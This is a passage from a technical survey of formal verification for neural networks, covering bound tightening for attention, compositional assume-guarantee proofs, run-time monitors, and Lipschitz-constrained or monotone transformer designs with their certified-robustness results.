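Better product bounds matter more in deeper models, because each attention layer starts from the errors of the last. Liu and colleagues tested models with up to six layers, as well as TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. Their optimised bounds were about as good as Shi's with one layer, but certified a radius up to 3.6 times as large with six layers and up to about 2.7 times as large for TinyBERT. These largest gains were for changes to one word, measured by the sum of absolute changes. The optimisation can get stuck, and in one case it did worse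 than the fixed bounds.

Branch-and-bound can tighten any of these bounds. α,β-CROWN can split a ReLU into its two cases, and it can also split the range of a number that enters a product or an exponential. Halving the range of x halves the mean gap between the bounds on xy, and halving both ranges cuts it to a quarter. If both factors range from −1 to 1, reducing the mean gap from 1 to 0.01 takes about 100 pieces for that product alone. With ten tokens and keys of length 64, one attention head has 6,400 such products.

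Splitting them all would take too much computation, so a verifier has to pick the ones that most affect the margin. This helps explain why α,β-CROWN settled only 123 of the 200 cases in the competition's ViT benchmark, even though those networks have just two or three layers.

Exact answers are possible for some small transformers. *Are Transformers More Robust?* replaces softmax with sparsemax, a similar function made of linear pieces, so that a mixed-integer program with quadratic constraints can find the smallest change that alters the prediction. This avoids softmax's exponential but doesn't solve the problem for ordinary attention.

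### Word changes and embedding balls

Most of these certificates cover a ball around a word's embedding. The ball may contain no other word, and a synonym may lie far outside it. The certificates also apply only to a fixed number of tokens, so they don't cover insertions or deletions. Allowing inputs of any length can make exact verification undecidable.

Checking word changes one by one is possible only for short sentences with few alternatives. A 20-word sentence with three options for each word has about 3.5 billion versions. Bonaert and colleagues instead enclosed all the synonyms of each word in a zonotope and certified the whole set at once. This worked for many long sentences in which every word could change, where checking each combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. Their proof covers real substitutions, as long as the list of synonyms is right.

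In *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2026) changed the embeddings to make such proofs easier. They first trained the embedding layer to place related words, such as "male" and "female", very close together, then kept it fixed while training the rest of the model. A zonotope verifier searched for the largest radius within which every word's embedding could vary while the prediction provably stayed the same. If that radius was at least the distance between the related words, no substitution among them could change the prediction.

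One task was to predict from a description of a person whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. A model with eight transformer blocks received certificates for 90% of 50 test sentences. With ten blocks, the figure fell to 12%, although both models were 88% accurate. A three-block model that detects toxic comments received certificates for 50% of its test sentences.

These certificates cover only tiny balls. In the income task, the gender-related words were at most 0.0003 apart in any coordinate, so training had already made the model treat them almost identically. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether the ten-block model was less fair or only harder to verify. They left out BERT because they considered it intractable for current verifiers.

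A ball can also contain sentences that should get a different answer. Casadio and colleagues studied a classifier that must recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a human. A language model rephrased one such question as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which has a different meaning. If the new question's embedding falls inside the verified region, the certificate guarantees that the classifier will misclassify it.

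They got better results by building regions from sentences instead of distances. They generated variations of a sentence, embedded them, and enclosed the embeddings in a box rotated to fit them closely. These regions were easier to verify than balls and contained more unseen sentences with the right meaning. But the network they verified takes the embedding of a whole sentence as its input, so the proof doesn't cover the language model that computes the embedding.

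## Can proofs about parts of a network be joined into a proof about the whole?

Proofs about the parts of a network can be joined into a proof about the whole whenever the proof about each part establishes what the proof about the next part assumes. This holds for every network, constrained or not. The difficulty is finding a statement about the values passed between two parts that is true and narrow enough to finish the proof.

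### The sequential rule

Suppose part 1 of a network computes intermediate values z from the input, and part 2 computes the output from z. Let A be the assumption about the input, for example that it lies in a certain box, and let G be the property to prove. The interface condition I is a statement about z. The rule has two premises and a conclusion:

- Part 1 takes every input that satisfies A to a z that satisfies I.
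- Part 2 takes every z that satisfies I to an output that satisfies G.
- Therefore the whole network takes every input that satisfies A to an output that satisfies G.

Tracing any single input through both parts shows why this works. The rule extends to any number of parts, with one interface condition at each cut. Computer scientists developed this method, called assume-guarantee reasoning, in the 1980s to verify large software systems.

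In the toy network from the first section, part 1 can compute h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and part 2 can compute the margin 1.5 − h₁ − h₂. For x between −1 and 1, the proof succeeds or fails depending on the interface condition.

| Interface condition | Does part 1 guarantee it? | Is it enough for part 2? |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0 and 1 | Yes | No, it allows a margin of −0.5 |
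| h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0 and 0.7 | No, h₁ = 1 at x = 1 | Yes, the margin is at least 0.1 |
| h₁ + h₂ is at most 1 | Yes | Yes, the margin is at least 0.5 |

The box in the top row is the smallest one guaranteed to contain part 1's outputs, so no box can work at this cut. A zonotope works because the rule for undecided ReLUs gives h₁ = 0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₂ and h₂ = 0.25 − 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₃, and their sum never exceeds 1.

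Interval bound propagation is already an assume-guarantee proof. It shows that each layer maps one box into the next, so every box between two layers is an interface condition. Zonotope propagation does the same, but its conditions also record linear dependence between activations.

If the property is true, a suitable interface condition exists at every cut. The narrowest is the set of all z that part 1 produces, and the widest is the set of all z from which part 2 satisfies G. Any condition between the two works. In the toy network, the widest is h₁ + h₂ < 1.5. But computing either set exactly can be as hard as verifying the whole network, so verifiers search for a simpler shape that fits between them. Sometimes no convex shape fits, as in the earlier example where part 1 never produces the midpoint (1, 1).

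### CoVeNN

Duong et al. (2025), in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, introduced CoVeNN, a program that applies the sequential rule to networks too large for a verifier to handle in one piece. It runs an existing verifier on one part at a time, in four steps:

1. It cuts the network between layers, preferring late cuts that few numbers cross. Each part is as large as the verifier can handle.
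2. It computes a coarse box at each cut and tries to prove the property from the last one. If this works, it stops.
3. It guesses a tighter box. A gradient search looks for the lowest and highest values that each neuron at the cut really takes. The search probably misses some values, so CoVeNN chooses limits part of the way from these values to the coarse ones. It does this only for the neurons with the widest ranges.
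4. It asks the verifier to prove the guess, loosens any limit that fails, and tries the last part again.

CoVeNN can still use a guess that the verifier fails to prove. Suppose it guesses that a neuron's value Y is at least r, but the verifier can prove only that Y ≥ r − 0.4. CoVeNN then uses this weaker bound. Every condition it finally relies on is therefore proved, even though its guesses came from a sample.

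In Duong and colleagues' example, the inputs satisfy −2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, and the property is that output y₁ exceeds output y₂. Two neurons, n₁ and n₂, carry values across the cut.

| Box at the cut | Limits on n₁ | Limits on n₂ | Does part 1 guarantee it? | Is it enough for part 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | −5 to 5 | −10 to 10 | Yes | No |
| Sampled | −2 to 2 | −4 to 4 | No | Yes |
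| Guessed | −3 to 3 | −5 to 5 | Not proved | Yes |
| Loosened | −4 to 4 | −7 to 7 | Yes | Yes |

The loosened box is enough for part 2, so the sampled and guessed boxes, which lie inside it, must be enough too. The numbers are only illustrative, because no single rule for going part of the way would give both 3 and 5.

The main experiment tested 20 robustness properties on each of seven image networks. Three are autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct images, and four are residual classifiers. CoVeNN used the verifier NeuralSAT on the individual parts. The table shows how many properties each program proved on a graphics processor with 24 GB of memory. The breakdown by network comes from the submitted version of *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*.

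| Network | Layers | CoVeNN | CoVeNN with coarse boxes only | NeuralSAT alone | α,β-CROWN alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, basic | 20 | 20 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Autoencoder, wide | 20 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Autoencoder, deep | 28 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual, 6 blocks | 20 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Residual, 12 blocks | 38 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual, 18 blocks | 56 | 18 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual, 36 blocks | 110 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
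| Total of 140 | | 95 | 45 | 14 | 11 |

The gain came largely from using less memory. On the smallest residual network, which fits in the processor's memory, CoVeNN proved no more than NeuralSAT did on its own. In a separate test on residual networks of increasing depth, CoVeNN and NeuralSAT proved the same number of properties at 3, 6 and 9 blocks. From 12 blocks on, both ordinary verifiers ran out of memory on every property, while CoVeNN still proved between six and eight out of ten. Moving the ordinary verifiers to the computer's main memory didn't help, because either the operating system stopped them or a single pass took more than 30 minutes.

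Tightening the boxes helped most on the autoencoders, where it raised the number of properties proved from 3 to 44. It didn't increase the number for the residual networks with 38 and 110 layers. CoVeNN proved 59 properties when it used α,β-CROWN instead of NeuralSAT to check the parts. Several of α,β-CROWN's optimisations don't support a type of layer that the autoencoders use, and nobody tuned it for these networks, so comparing the two verifiers is less informative than comparing the results with and without cuts.

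CoVeNN can't report counterexamples. No program in the study settled the other 42 properties, so some of them may be false. CoVeNN also uses only boxes as interface conditions, so tightening can at best reach the smallest true box. In the toy network the coarse box is already that small, so further rounds of tightening would not help.

The experiment also provides little evidence about constrained layers or transformers, because Duong and colleagues imposed no monotonicity, Lipschitz or convexity constraint on any layer, and none of the seven networks contained attention. CoVeNN could cut a transformer between blocks, but a verifier would still have to find useful bounds for the attention inside each part.

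### What a constrained part contributes

If part 1 is constrained to be monotone and its input lies in a box, CoVeNN doesn't have to guess or loosen limits on part 1's outputs. Running part 1 at the box's lowest and highest corners gives the smallest box that contains those outputs.

That box may still contain points that part 1 never produces. In the earlier example with outputs x and 0.9x, the box contains (1, 1.8), so subtracting the second output from the first gave a lower bound of −0.8 instead of 0.1.

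To exclude the unreachable points, the verifier needs limits on differences between outputs, such as z₁ − z₂ ≥ 0.1. Extra limits on sums would not help. All outputs of a monotone part reach their highest values at one input corner and their lowest at another, so the box already gives the exact maximum and minimum of every sum with non-negative weights. Bounding a difference exactly can be NP-hard, as the maximum cut example showed, but an inexact bound may be enough for part 2.

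For a Lipschitz-bounded part, the interface condition can be a bound on distance. If the input stays within r of a point x₀, and part 1 has Lipschitz constant L, then its output z stays within Lr of its value at x₀. However many coordinates z has, the verifier needs only one run of part 1, to find z at x₀, and one number, the radius Lr. The bound is the same in every direction, so it can be loose in some of them. For example, a layer that leaves x₁ unchanged and divides x₂ by 100 has Lipschitz constant 1, so the bound allows the second output coordinate to vary as much as the first, although its true range is 100 times smaller.

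A verifier can quickly compute exact lower bounds on the outputs of a convex part, but generally not exact upper bounds. The lower bounds are enough if the next part is monotone and the property is a lower bound on that part's output, because the output can't be less than the next part's value at those bounds.

Proving bounds for each part of a network separately can lose precision. Suppose part 1 computes x² and (1 − x)² for x between 0 and 1, and part 2 adds them. Each square can be as low as 0, so if the proof about part 1 bounds them separately, the joined proof gives a lower bound of 0 for the sum. But the squares are never both 0 for the same x, and the true minimum of the sum is 0.5. The whole network computes a convex function of x, so a verifier that didn't split the network could find this minimum exactly.

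### Which interface conditions fit together

Neighbouring parts may need different kinds of interface condition. A verifier can convert one kind into another by enclosing the guaranteed set in a set of the required shape. This is always sound, but the new set is often larger.

| Part 1 guarantees | Part 2 assumes | What the conversion loses |
|---|---|---|
| Box | Zonotope | Nothing |
| Zonotope | Box | All dependence between coordinates |
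| Box with half-width r in each of n coordinates | Euclidean ball | The radius grows to √n·r |
| Euclidean ball of radius r | Box | The half-width stays r, but corners lie √n·r from the centre |
| Box | Lower limits only | Only the upper limits, which part 2 doesn't use |
| Lower limits only | Box | No conversion is possible without upper limits |

Converting between balls and boxes does the most damage in large networks, because the factor √n grows with the number of coordinates, n. In a transformer with 64 tokens of 256 numbers each, 16,384 numbers pass from one block to the next, and √16,384 is 128. A design that alternates between parts that need boxes and parts that need balls could therefore lose a factor of 128 each time it converts a ball to a box and back.

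Measuring distance by the largest single change avoids the conversion, because a ball in that measure is a box with equal sides. But the Lipschitz constants may then be larger. The 64 × 64 orthogonal matrix from the Lipschitz section has a constant of 1 for Euclidean distance but 8 (√64) for the largest single change, which is the same factor the conversion would have lost.

A verifier can also keep several conditions. If part 1 guarantees both a box and a ball, then z lies in their overlap, and the proof about part 2 can use whichever is more useful. This helps only if both conditions come directly from part 1, since converting one into the other adds no information. The multi-norm zonotopes of Bonaert and colleagues combine both kinds of limit in a single set.

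The fixed range of a normalised coordinate can also serve as an interface condition, and it requires no proof about the earlier layers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* uses this range to stop the bounds from widening indefinitely with depth, but the range is usually far too wide to complete a robustness proof.

Other work on transformers proves only the second premise of the sequential rule. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) checks whether a decision stays the same when the values at a chosen point inside the network vary within a box. A guarantee about inputs would also require a proof that the earlier layers keep those values in the box.

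### Distances between transformer blocks

Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, used a distance as the interface condition to compare two versions of a language model. Each block of the original has a replacement whose output differs by at most εᵢ on the same input. If the two versions enter block i at a distance dᵢ from each other, and the block's Lipschitz constant is Lᵢ, then they leave it at a distance of at most

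dᵢ₊₁ = Lᵢdᵢ + εᵢ.

Repeating this for all the blocks bounds the difference at the end. Andric proved the theorem in the proof assistant Lean.

The bound is useless for a real model because the constants multiply. For five of the 22 blocks of TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, the estimated constants ranged from about 160,000 to 600,000. If each later block had a constant of only 100,000, the bound would allow a difference of 0.002 after the first block to grow to about 10¹⁰² by the end. The largest difference Andric measured anywhere on ten test prompts was 2.13.

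Another experiment shows how much the constants overestimate the growth of a change. Andric reduced the output of block 15's feed-forward sublayer to a third of its size, which changed the block's output by up to 4.26 and the last block's output by up to 42.23. The change grew about tenfold over the remaining six blocks, while six constants of 100,000 multiplied together would allow it to grow by a factor of 10³⁰.

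The experiments don't establish the theorem's assumptions either. Andric measured the errors εᵢ on a few prompts but did not prove bounds on them for all inputs. The replacement blocks also had the same weights as the originals and differed only in the software that ran them, so the small errors don't show that a simpler block would work. The theorem is sound, and tighter constants would make it more useful. This is a reason to build blocks with small Lipschitz constants from the start.

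### Do trained networks have natural parts?

A network can always be cut between layers, but the cut may separate values that later layers need to use together. A network might be easier to verify if its parts did separate tasks. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained classifiers can be divided this way, with one part for each class.

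For each class, they kept the trained weights fixed and learned which neurons or channels to remove. They then required three things of the resulting parts:

- Together, the parts had to disagree with the original network on at most 10% of the inputs closest to a change of decision.
- No two parts could share more than half of the units they used between them.
- Each part had to leave out at least 30% of the original units.

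A small version of the BERT language model met all three requirements on DBPedia-14, a task of sorting text into 14 topics. The parts disagreed with the original on 5.2% of the difficult inputs, and the largest overlap was 36%. On AG News, which has four topics, disagreement rose to 21%. A convolutional network and a vision transformer both failed on CIFAR-10. Parts that reproduced the original decisions used almost the same units, while parts with different units changed too many decisions.

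Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers largely preserve their decisions when divided and that vision models often don't. The evidence for language transformers is thin, since one of the two language tasks failed. Agreement between the divided and original networks was measured only on samples, so a proof about the parts would not carry over to the original network. It would apply to the divided network if somebody deployed that instead.

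The results suggest that ordinary training seldom produces independent parts, so a designer who wants them probably has to build them in. The results don't rule out cuts between layers, which CoVeNN made successfully in image classifiers.

### Checking an assumption at run time

When nobody can prove the first premise of the sequential rule, a program can instead check the interface condition each time the network runs. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, on a network from Audi that reads camera images and suggests where a car should go next.

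They wanted to prove statements such as "if the road bends to the right, the network never suggests steering far to the left". No formula defines which images show a road bending to the right, so they trained a small classifier to recognise such roads from the values in one of the network's last layers. They then verified only the part of the network after that layer, together with the classifier. A counterexample would be a set of values for that layer that the classifier labels as a right-hand bend but that makes the network suggest steering far to the left.

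Cheng and colleagues derived the interface condition from data, by running the network on images from a section of a German motorway and recording the lowest and highest value of each neuron at the cut. If a neuron's values ranged from −0.1 to 0.6, the proof assumed that they would always stay in that range, and a monitor in the car would raise a warning if they left it. The box formed by these ranges was often too coarse, so the researchers sometimes also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons. A box around a monotone part's outputs lacks limits of this kind.

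Under these assumptions, they proved that the network's steering output never points far to the left on a right-hand bend. They couldn't prove that it never points straight ahead, and suspected a weakness in the network itself. For some other properties, the method failed at an earlier step. For example, a classifier trained to detect traffic in neighbouring lanes did little better than chance, probably because the last layers had discarded that information.

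The result is weaker than an ordinary certificate in two ways. First, the proof doesn't cover any images of right-hand bends that the classifier fails to recognise. Second, the monitor guarantees only a warning when the interface condition fails, not that the condition will hold, so the car needs a safe response to the warning. Cheng and colleagues argue that such a monitor is useful even without a proof, because unusual values can reveal gaps in the training data. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan stress in a later tutorial, *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (2023), that the design of a monitor depends on data from outside the system's normal operating conditions.

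A monitor also cannot establish robustness by itself, because it checks only the image that arrives, while robustness concerns all the similar images that might have arrived. A Lipschitz bound on part 1 would solve this problem. If the Lipschitz constant is L and the image changes by at most ε, the values part 1 produces change by at most Lε. The monitor then only has to check that each observed value lies at least Lε inside its limits.

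### Contracts for systems that contain a network

Engineers also use assume-guarantee reasoning for systems in which a neural network is one of several components. The interface conditions are easier to write for these systems because they concern quantities such as speed or the colour of a traffic light. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) describe a car that must stop within three seconds of a traffic light turning red. They divide the proof into two contracts, each with an assumption and a guarantee. The braking system must stop the car within three seconds whenever the network classifies the light as red, and the network must classify the light as red whenever it is red.

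The network's contract is the difficult one. Păsăreanu and colleagues propose clustering training inputs that share a label, then proving that the network gives that label everywhere in the region around each cluster. They had tested this on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, starting from about 2.7 million inputs. They proved that the network gives the right label throughout 125 regions and never gives particular wrong labels in another 52. Outside the proved regions, a run-time guard has to switch the system to a safe action. ACAS Xu has only five varying inputs. A camera image has far more, so comparable regions would cover a far smaller share of all possible images.

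A designer can also work backwards from the rest of the system. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) computes the weakest assumption about a network's outputs that keeps the system safe, which is the widest interface condition described earlier. This is possible because the rest of the system is small enough. A monitor then checks the network's outputs against the assumption, so nobody needs to analyse the network.

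Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, joined the two halves of such a proof in software. A neural network verifier proves that the network satisfies a contract, and a theorem prover (a program that checks mathematical proofs) establishes that any function satisfying the contract keeps the system safe. Their example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. At each step the wind changes by at most 1, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. A network receives the new reading s′ and the previous reading s and returns a change of velocity c. The contract is

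|c + 2s′ − s| < 1.25 whenever |s| and |s′| are at most 3.25.

A short calculation shows why this is enough. If p and p′ are the previous and current distances from the middle of the road, the next distance is p″ = 2p′ − p + c + δ, where δ is the change in the wind. Each reading is the true distance plus an error, so s = p + e and s′ = p′ + e′. Substituting the contract cancels p and p′ and leaves

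|p″| < 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 + 1.25 + 1 = 3.

The car therefore stays within 3 units of the middle, and its next reading stays within 3.25, so the contract applies again at the next step. If the car starts at rest in the middle in still air, it stays within 3 units forever. This reasoning is sound even though the network's guarantee depends on readings that depend on the network, because each step relies only on earlier ones.

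Daggitt and colleagues checked this kind of proof in four theorem provers, and used one of them to prove that a medical device that changes continuously over time would always stay safe. Verifiers that track how a network and a machine behave together usually give guarantees only for a limited period. The contract also lets engineers replace the network without repeating the proof about the car, as long as the new network satisfies the same contract.

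Designers can also divide the task instead of the network. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues split a driving task into segments, such as straight stretches and turns, and trained a separate network for each. This can keep every network small enough to verify.

None of these contracts makes a large network easier to verify on its own. Daggitt and colleagues treat the network as a single component because the numbers inside it have no readable meaning that a contract could be based on. Constrained layers could supply interface conditions even without that meaning, since a box or a distance can be defined with arithmetic alone.

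## What happened when parts of a transformer were constrained?

Some researchers have constrained a transformer's feed-forward sublayers and left attention unchanged. The networks lost little accuracy, but this work has so far produced only test results, not proofs. Others also changed attention and obtained proofs, but these cover only weak guarantees, small networks or short lists of inputs.

### Monotone feed-forward sublayers

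In *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026) made every feed-forward sublayer of a language model monotone and left attention and normalisation unconstrained. They reasoned that attention could handle words that reverse a meaning, such as "not", while the feed-forward sublayers would only refine the meaning.

The sublayers are monotone in chosen directions. A matrix A, fixed before training, turns a token's vector h into a shorter list of scores, Ah. Each score should measure some quality of the text, such as how serious a described risk is. One way to find such directions is to train linear classifiers on pairs of prompts in which one prompt makes a stronger statement than the other. The sublayer then computes

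F(h) = h + A†g(Ah),

where g is a small network with non-negative weights and activations that never decrease, and A† is a matrix for which AA† = I. The proof takes one line:

AF(h) = Ah + AA†g(Ah) = Ah + g(Ah).

If no score in Ah falls, neither term on the right can fall, so no score falls after the sublayer either.

The proof does not cover the individual coordinates of h. Suppose h has two coordinates, the only score is h₁ − h₂, and g leaves its input unchanged. Then A† is the column (½, −½), and the sublayer turns (3, 1) into (4, 0). Raising the first input coordinate from 3 to 5 changes the output to (7, −1). The score after the sublayer rises from 4 to 8, as proved, but the second coordinate falls from 0 to −1.

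Cooper and colleagues offer no robustness certificate and don't claim that the whole transformer is monotone. If A is the identity matrix, their sublayer has the same form as the monotone sublayers in the earlier reduction, where exact verification remained NP-hard because attention was unconstrained.

The experiment used T5-small, a model that reads one text and writes another. About 24 million of its roughly 60 million parameters are in the feed-forward sublayers. A monotone version and an ordinary version started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same summarisation data. Both were then attacked with HotFlip, which calculates the gradient of the loss for each word's embedding, meaning how the loss would change if the embedding moved slightly. HotFlip picks the five positions with the largest gradients and replaces the word at each one with the word that, according to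 the gradient, would increase the loss most.

| Model | ROUGE-L on 200 articles | Successful attacks on 100 articles | Average rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original T5-small | 26.6 | 69% | 0.42 |
| Further trained, ordinary | 25.0 | 63% | 0.35 |
| Further trained, monotone | 24.2 | 19% | 0.14 |

ROUGE-L measures how much a summary overlaps with one written by a person. The difference between 25.0 and 24.2 is within sampling error. The fairest comparison for the attacks is between 63% and 19%, because those two models had the same extra training. Cooper and colleagues repeated the attack with two more random seeds and got identical results, but they used the same trained models, so the repeats don't show how another training run would turn out.

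### Robustness or weaker gradients?

Cooper and colleagues attribute the result to weaker gradients. If an activation function levels off for large inputs, a neuron with a large input passes on almost no gradient. With non-negative weights, raising the sublayer's scores further can't bring that neuron back into the function's steep range. A gradient-based attack then gets less information from the gradients.

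But the same explanation would apply if the model were just as fragile and only harder to attack with HotFlip, a problem researchers call gradient masking. Suppose a classifier's margin is 1 − ReLU(10x − 1), where the ReLU term is monotone. At x = 0 the margin is 1 and its slope is zero, so an attacker can't use the gradient to choose a direction. But increasing x to 0.3 lowers the margin to −1, which means the classifier gets the input wrong.

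Monotonicity alone doesn't limit how much a sublayer amplifies a change in its input. For example, x + 100ReLU(x) is monotone but multiplies differences between positive inputs by 101. The explanation also depends on an activation that levels off for large inputs, which ReLU doesn't do.

An attack that tries replacement words and measures the loss directly would help distinguish the two possibilities, as would applying the replacements found for the ordinary model to the monotone one. The closest test in the paper used universal triggers, short strings of tokens placed before every input, which the researchers found by searching one position at a time. The triggers raised the loss by 0.73% for the monotone model and 0.89% for the ordinary one. They barely worked on any model, so this test can't show which possibility is correct.

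The paper also defines a successful attack in two ways. The description of the experiment requires ROUGE-L to fall by more than 10%, while the results count a rise of more than 10% in the loss. These aren't equivalent, because a higher loss doesn't necessarily mean a worse summary. The second definition also slightly favours the monotone model, because its loss is higher to begin with. The reported averages imply that an attack had to add about 0.27 to the monotone model's loss but only about 0.22 to the ordinary model's. This difference can't explain most of the gap, since the average rise in loss was also much smaller for the monotone model.

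The paper describes the method as a defence against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), but it reports no jailbreak test. The T5-small results are for summarising news articles.

A different method has stronger evidence, from attacks that don't use gradients. *ART* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) kept the standard architecture and added a penalty to the training loss. The penalty sums upper limits on how fast each output of each attention layer can change with each input. The test used a 12-layer version of BERT and 1,000 film reviews. TextFooler, an attack that queries the model to find damaging synonyms, reduced ordinary BERT's accuracy from 92.1% to 10.3%. With the penalty, the attack reduced accuracy from 91.9% to 85.3%.

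Gradient masking is a less likely explanation here, because TextFooler uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients. But the calculated bounds apply only to the output of a single attention layer, and the main results of Bouri and colleagues are accuracies measured under attack.

### Transformers with an enforced Lipschitz bound

Newhouse and colleagues constrained every part of the transformer. They turned residual connections into weighted averages, removed layer normalisation, and limited the norm of each weight matrix after every training step. They also divided attention scores by the key length d instead of √d.

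They measure a token's size by its root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average squared coordinate. They define the distance between two inputs as the largest RMS change in any token. If queries, keys and values all have an RMS of at most 1, attention with the new scaling has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. They also divide attention's output by 3, because each token affects the output through its query, key and value.

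This scaling prevents attention from focusing sharply. Each score lies between −1 and 1, so one token's weight can be at most e² (about 7.4) times another's. Among 100 tokens, none can receive more than about 7% of the attention. Multiplying the scores by a larger factor allows sharper focus but raises the Lipschitz bound.

The constraints did little harm on a small task. A transformer with 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted the next character in Shakespeare's plays with 60% accuracy. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger published model, although the larger model used a different optimiser and may not have been well tuned.

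The results were much worse for a model with 145 million parameters trained on text from the internet.

| Limit on matrix norms | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 0.7 billion |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 2.8 billion |
| Standard design, no limit | None | 39.4% | 0.7 billion |

The model with a bound of 10 lost almost half of the standard model's accuracy. Matching the standard model required four times as much training text and a bound too large to certify anything.

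The largest bound probably overstates the network's real sensitivity by an enormous factor. On a sample of 393,000 tokens, no number inside that network exceeded 160, while numbers inside the standard model reached 148,480.

Even a bound of 10 may be too large to guarantee that the prediction stays the same when one word changes. Two unrelated embeddings with an RMS of 1 typically differ by an RMS of about 1.4, so the bound would allow the output scores to change by an RMS of about 14. Newhouse and colleagues tested resistance to attack only on the small image classifiers described earlier, which have no attention. They report no certified radii for their transformers.

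### Attention based on distance

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved that standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant and proposed a replacement that has one. The replacement scores a query q against a key k by −‖q − k‖² instead of their dot product, so a token attends most to tokens close to it.

The earlier example with the tokens −c, 0 and c shows why this helps. With standard attention, the slope of the middle output is 67 at c = 10 and grows with c². With distance-based scores, the slope is about 1.42 at c = 1 and almost exactly 1 at c = 10. As c increases, the outer tokens' values get larger, but their weights shrink much faster.

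The bound holds only if queries and keys use the same matrix. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* notes that the bound depends on the number of tokens but not on the size of the token vectors.

*CertViT* (Gupta and Verma, 2023) used this attention in vision transformers. The method shrinks the weights of a trained network and then adjusts each layer so that its outputs stay close to the originals. The table compares the resulting transformers with convolutional networks constrained in the same way. Certified accuracy is for Euclidean changes of up to 36/255.

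| Dataset | Transformer accuracy | Transformer certified accuracy | Best convolutional certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.1% | 33.1% | 69.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 46.2% | 9.1% | 25.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 36.3% | 2.3% | 26.3% |

The method was also applied to 14 transformers already trained on ImageNet. Only the two smallest, with about 5 million parameters each, received any certificates. The better of the two had 57.9% accuracy and 21.7% certified accuracy. The Lipschitz bounds of the other 12 ranged from 72.9 to about 4 × 10¹⁰.

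Constraining the weights reduced accuracy more than switching to distance-based attention did. In the better of the two small transformers, the switch reduced accuracy from 63.0% to 62.5%, and constraining the weights then reduced it to 57.9%. With distance-based attention alone, the network had a bound of about 2 × 10²⁷.

The certified accuracies may be slightly too high. Gupta and Verma use 1.12 as the steepest slope of GeLU, a smooth activation function, but the true value is about 1.129. Over 12 blocks, this could understate the Lipschitz constant by up to 10%. They also estimate matrix norms by power iteration, which can underestimate them.

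LipsFormer, another design, compares the directions of queries and keys and ignores their lengths. It also replaces layer normalisation with a step that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. To compare directions, it divides each vector by its length, and the denominator needs a small positive constant, as it does in layer normalisation. Newhouse and colleagues point out that the official code appears to set this constant to zero in one place, which may leave the network with no finite bound. In their comparison, a LipsFormer language model had a bound of 10¹³⁰ and an accuracy of 30.1%.

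Brau and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that they knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stabilising training than to certification.

Some designs therefore remove attention altogether. *LipShiFT* (2025) replaces it with shifts, which move some of each image patch's features to a neighbouring patch and preserve the distance between any two inputs. It does so partly because the bound for distance-based attention depends on the input's size. *LipNeXt* also replaces attention with shifts.

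On ImageNet, LipNeXt's 57.0% accuracy was close to that of the better certified transformer from Gupta and Verma, but its certified accuracy at the same radius was almost twice as high, at 41.2%. LipNeXt had 2 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing attention. A shift moves information by only one patch per layer and in the same way for every image, while attention can connect any two patches, depending on their content.

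### Transformers that a solver can check

Neel Somani, in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, chose components that an automated constraint solver can handle exactly.

Sparsemax, which *Are Transformers More Robust?* had already used for exact verification, replaces softmax. If two tokens' scores differ by t, where t is less than 1, the higher-scoring token gets a weight of (1 + t)/2. A difference of 0.5 gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and a difference of 1 or more gives all the weight to the higher-scoring token. LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant, replaces a smooth activation function. BandNorm replaces layer normalisation. It subtracts the mean and limits the total size of the positive and negative parts, without dividing by a standard deviation.

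Somani first trained a transformer with about 8,000 parameters to do two tasks, to choose the right closing quotation mark and to choose the right closing bracket. For each task, Somani extracted a circuit, a small set of the network's connections that could do the task when the others were deleted. The solver proved that each circuit gave the right answer on all 128 possible inputs for its task, and that the answer stayed the same if each coordinate of the final hidden vector changed by up to 0.01.

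Running the circuit on all 128 inputs would have settled the first property. The second property covers infinitely many vectors, but the changes come after all the attention layers, so the proof doesn't limit how attention would respond to a changed input.

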